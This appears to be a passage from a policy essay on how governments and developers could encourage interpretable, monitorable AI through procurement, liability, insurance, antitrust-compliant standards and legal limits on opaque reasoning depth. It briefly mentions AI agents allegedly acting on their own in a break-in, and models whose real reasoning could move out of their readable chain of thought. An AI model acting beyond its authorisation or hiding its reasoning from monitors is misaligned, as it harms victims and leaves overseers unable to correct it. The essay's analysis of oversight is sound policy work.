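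Unlike the other measures, research could give developers everywhere a reason to use interpretable designs, even in countries that would never sign an agreement, if it made those designs as cheap and capable as opaque ones. But research funding may not go to interpretable designs. Most of the benefits listed in the memo, such as correcting outdated facts in a trained model or removing dangerous knowledge, come from studying models that already exist. Better tools for studying them would improve post-hoc explanations and could leave developers with less reason to change how they build models.

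The Federation of American Scientists wants federal agencies to prefer interpretable models for high-stakes work, by counting poor understanding of a model as part of its cost. Suppose an agency can buy an opaque model for $10 million or an interpretable one for $12 million, and expects to lose $3 million from unforeseen faults in the opaque model but $500,000 from unforeseen faults in the interpretable one. The interpretable model is then cheaper, at a total of $12.5 million compared with $13 million.

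Such a preference could make the government the demanding customer that has been missing, as Ford was when it required its suppliers to have an environmental certificate. But agencies would have to rank models by interpretability, which the Federation of American Scientists concedes is currently difficult. Without a sound ranking, an agency might pay extra for explanations that are persuasive but inaccurate. Government demand, like demand from banks and hospitals, may also be too small to support a model near the frontier. The preference would have the most effect on narrow tasks, or if it became a condition that a large developer had to meet to sell any of its models to the government.

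### Liability and insurance

If courts made developers pay for the harm their models do to outsiders, developers would have a financial reason to prevent it. In the earlier example, an interpretable design cost $10 million, brought the developer $7 million in savings and sales, and spared third parties $6 million in accidents. Without liability, the developer would lose $3 million by adopting the design. Liability for only part of the harm would be enough to change its decision, as long as that part was more than half.

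Courts have not settled how much developers owe. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which alleges that the company violated a California computer fraud law and can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply. An unpredictable risk may make a company more careful in general, but the company can't use it to estimate how much a readable model would save.

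Liability could also discourage readable reasoning. The chains of thought that helped investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could help a plaintiff's lawyers. A developer might then prefer a model that leaves less evidence, just as a firm may prefer an opaque algorithm when audits work much better on explainable ones. Lawmakers could reverse this incentive by letting courts presume that a developer was at fault if it can't show how its model caused the harm. They could also reduce damages for developers that kept a readable record and monitored it.

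Insurance could replace the uncertain cost of lawsuits with a regular premium. An insurer that believed monitored models caused fewer accidents could charge their developers less, as the nuclear industry's insurer does for plants with good safety ratings. However, it would need either a long record of accidents or inspectors whose ratings it trusted, and AI has neither. Neither the developer nor its insurer could pay in full for a very large disaster, and because a developer can lose no more than it owns, it has too little reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

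### A shared standard and competition law

Developers could agree on an interpretability standard so that none of them has to give up capability alone. In the United States, the agreement would have to comply with the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering whether they have any benefits. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

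Felstead applies these rules to a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers would pause work after a model showed dangerous capabilities. The table's middle column gives an equivalent for readable reasoning.

| How developers coordinate | Equivalent for readable reasoning | Felstead's view of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Each developer limits its own use of recurrent depth | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
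| Developers sign a contract with one another | They agree not to release models that fail a monitorability test | Considerable risk that a court condemns it as an output restriction |
| Each makes a separate agreement with the same auditor | If one developer's model fails the test, all hold back similar models | Still risky, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
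| The law requires it | Every developer has to keep unwritten reasoning below a legal limit | No violation |

A technical standard carries less legal risk, because American courts must weigh the benefits when they judge the work of standards organisations. The body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed could define how to measure monitorability and leave each company to decide what score to accept. Helping the companies recover the cost would be legally risky. Felstead warns that if developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, a court might find the agreement illegal even if they meant to use the money for safety research.

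Uncertainty about antitrust law may also deter harmless cooperation. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination they permit. A sympathetic administration can't remove the legal risk by itself, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. But Altman has said that OpenAI can address safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's public models in 2025.

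The stronger objection is that companies may write a standard they already meet, as carmakers did when they set a modest test for automatic braking. For example, a standard based on OpenAI's statement about Astra might allow up to twice the depth of GPT-4. Evaluators inside each company could verify compliance fairly easily, and the limit would stop developers from adding many more loops. But it would permit Astra and would not address the effects of better initial training.

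Davies and Bearman describe a broader proposal by Greenblatt and others at Redwood Research. Developers would report their models' opaque serial depth and have outsiders verify it. Each developer would also publish a policy stating which architectures could reduce monitorability, what evidence would rule this out, and how much monitorability the developer would give up for better performance. Such a policy would at least let outsiders see when a developer had broken its own rule.

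### Legal requirements

A legal requirement applies to every developer that sells in a country, so developers don't have to trust each other, and it avoids the problem with competition law. It works best where interpretability reduces capability only slightly and an inspector can check it. Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models where an interpretable one performs equally well meets both conditions for many lending decisions. For language models, a limit on opaque serial depth would be easier to enforce than a requirement for faithful reasoning.

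Shah and Dragan propose requiring developers to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't make a model harder to monitor, a proposal Davies and Bearman also describe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about the model, and still allows a new technique that is better than the chain of thought. Its success would depend on how strict the regulator was. If the regulator accepted the developer's own tests, the rule would add little to voluntary disclosure.

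Requirements can also do harm. Requiring explanations can drive firms out of a market, and a law can become obsolete before it takes effect. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI. Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. State legislatures have been more active, mainly on chatbots and automated decisions, so American requirements are likely to apply to lending and hiring models before they apply to the most capable language models.

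### Developers outside an agreement

An agreement among the leading American companies would leave out much of the market. The accord's six signatories did not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. On OpenRouter, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23% of tokens by July 2026, although that figure excludes large companies with negotiated contracts.

No study has measured how much of the market must adopt interpretable designs for the practice to last, but the two-developer example with shared tools can be extended to illustrate it. An adopter loses $10 million in sales and gains a benefit worth $4 million if no rival adopts and $12 million if all do. Suppose there are many developers and the benefit grows evenly with the share of the market that has adopted, reaching $10 million at 75%. Developers then do better by adopting only when the share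 is above 75%, so adoption spreads above that level and collapses below it.

If developers with 40% of the market never adopt, the benefit to the rest can't exceed $8.8 million, so their agreement will fail without help. A subsidy, a purchasing preference or a saving on insurance worth more than $1.2 million to each adopter would be enough to sustain it. If only 23% of the market had adopted, each adopter would need about $4.2 million. Governments therefore don't have to get every developer to join, but they have to offer each adopter more support as the agreement covers less of the market.

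Holdouts also matter less if they are far behind. Suppose the best developer outside an agreement is nine months behind its members, and interpretable designs set the members back by three months. The members would still have the most capable models and would keep most of the customers who want that capability. If interpretable designs set them back by a year, the holdout would take the lead. A small setback is therefore important for keeping an agreement together as well as for starting one.

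Open-weight developers are hard to hold to a rule, but anyone who downloads a model can see whether it uses recurrent depth. A cloud service could therefore label the model, or a government department could refuse to buy it, without the developer's help. Neither could stop people from running the model on their own computers. Developers that depend on sales in Europe or America would have more reason to comply, because a legal requirement there would apply to foreign companies too.

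Agreement between rival governments would be harder. ABC News reports that Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with countries such as China is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. An agreement on readable reasoning would probably be at least as hard as one on testing, because each side would want to know how the other's models worked, and developers hesitate to reveal that even to evaluators in their own country.

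### The danger of backing one technique

Any of these measures could do harm by favouring a design that turns out not to work. If a government had required weight-sparse transformers, no developer could have built a frontier model that complied. If it had required concept layers, a bank could have bought a model whose "stable employment" label also carried information about religion. If it had required a written chain of thought, developers could have kept producing the text while more of the reasoning happened elsewhere. In the last two cases, the public would have believed the models were readable when only part of each was, which might be worse than knowing they were opaque.

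Money and rules that favour interpretability can also draw researchers away from better ideas. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that some people are sceptical of interpretability research, and says that a safety strategy also needs thorough testing and control measures, which limit the damage a misbehaving model can do. Someone who expects interpretability research to fail would spend the money on testing and control instead.

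Governments could reward developers for what people can do with a model, without choosing an interpretability technique. Anthropic's exercise with a planted fault suggests one way to measure this. An auditor could plant different faults in 20 copies of a model and see how many the developer's staff found within a week. If they found 14 with the model's interpretability features and a similar team found 9 without them, the features would get credit for the five extra faults. The auditor could use the same test for a points sheet, a concept layer or a chain of thought.

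Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and developers might prepare their staff for the kinds that auditors tend to plant. An opaque model with good post-hoc tools could also pass. A regulator that mainly wants to catch dangerous faults should probably accept that result, even though it would give developers less reason to build models that are interpretable by design.
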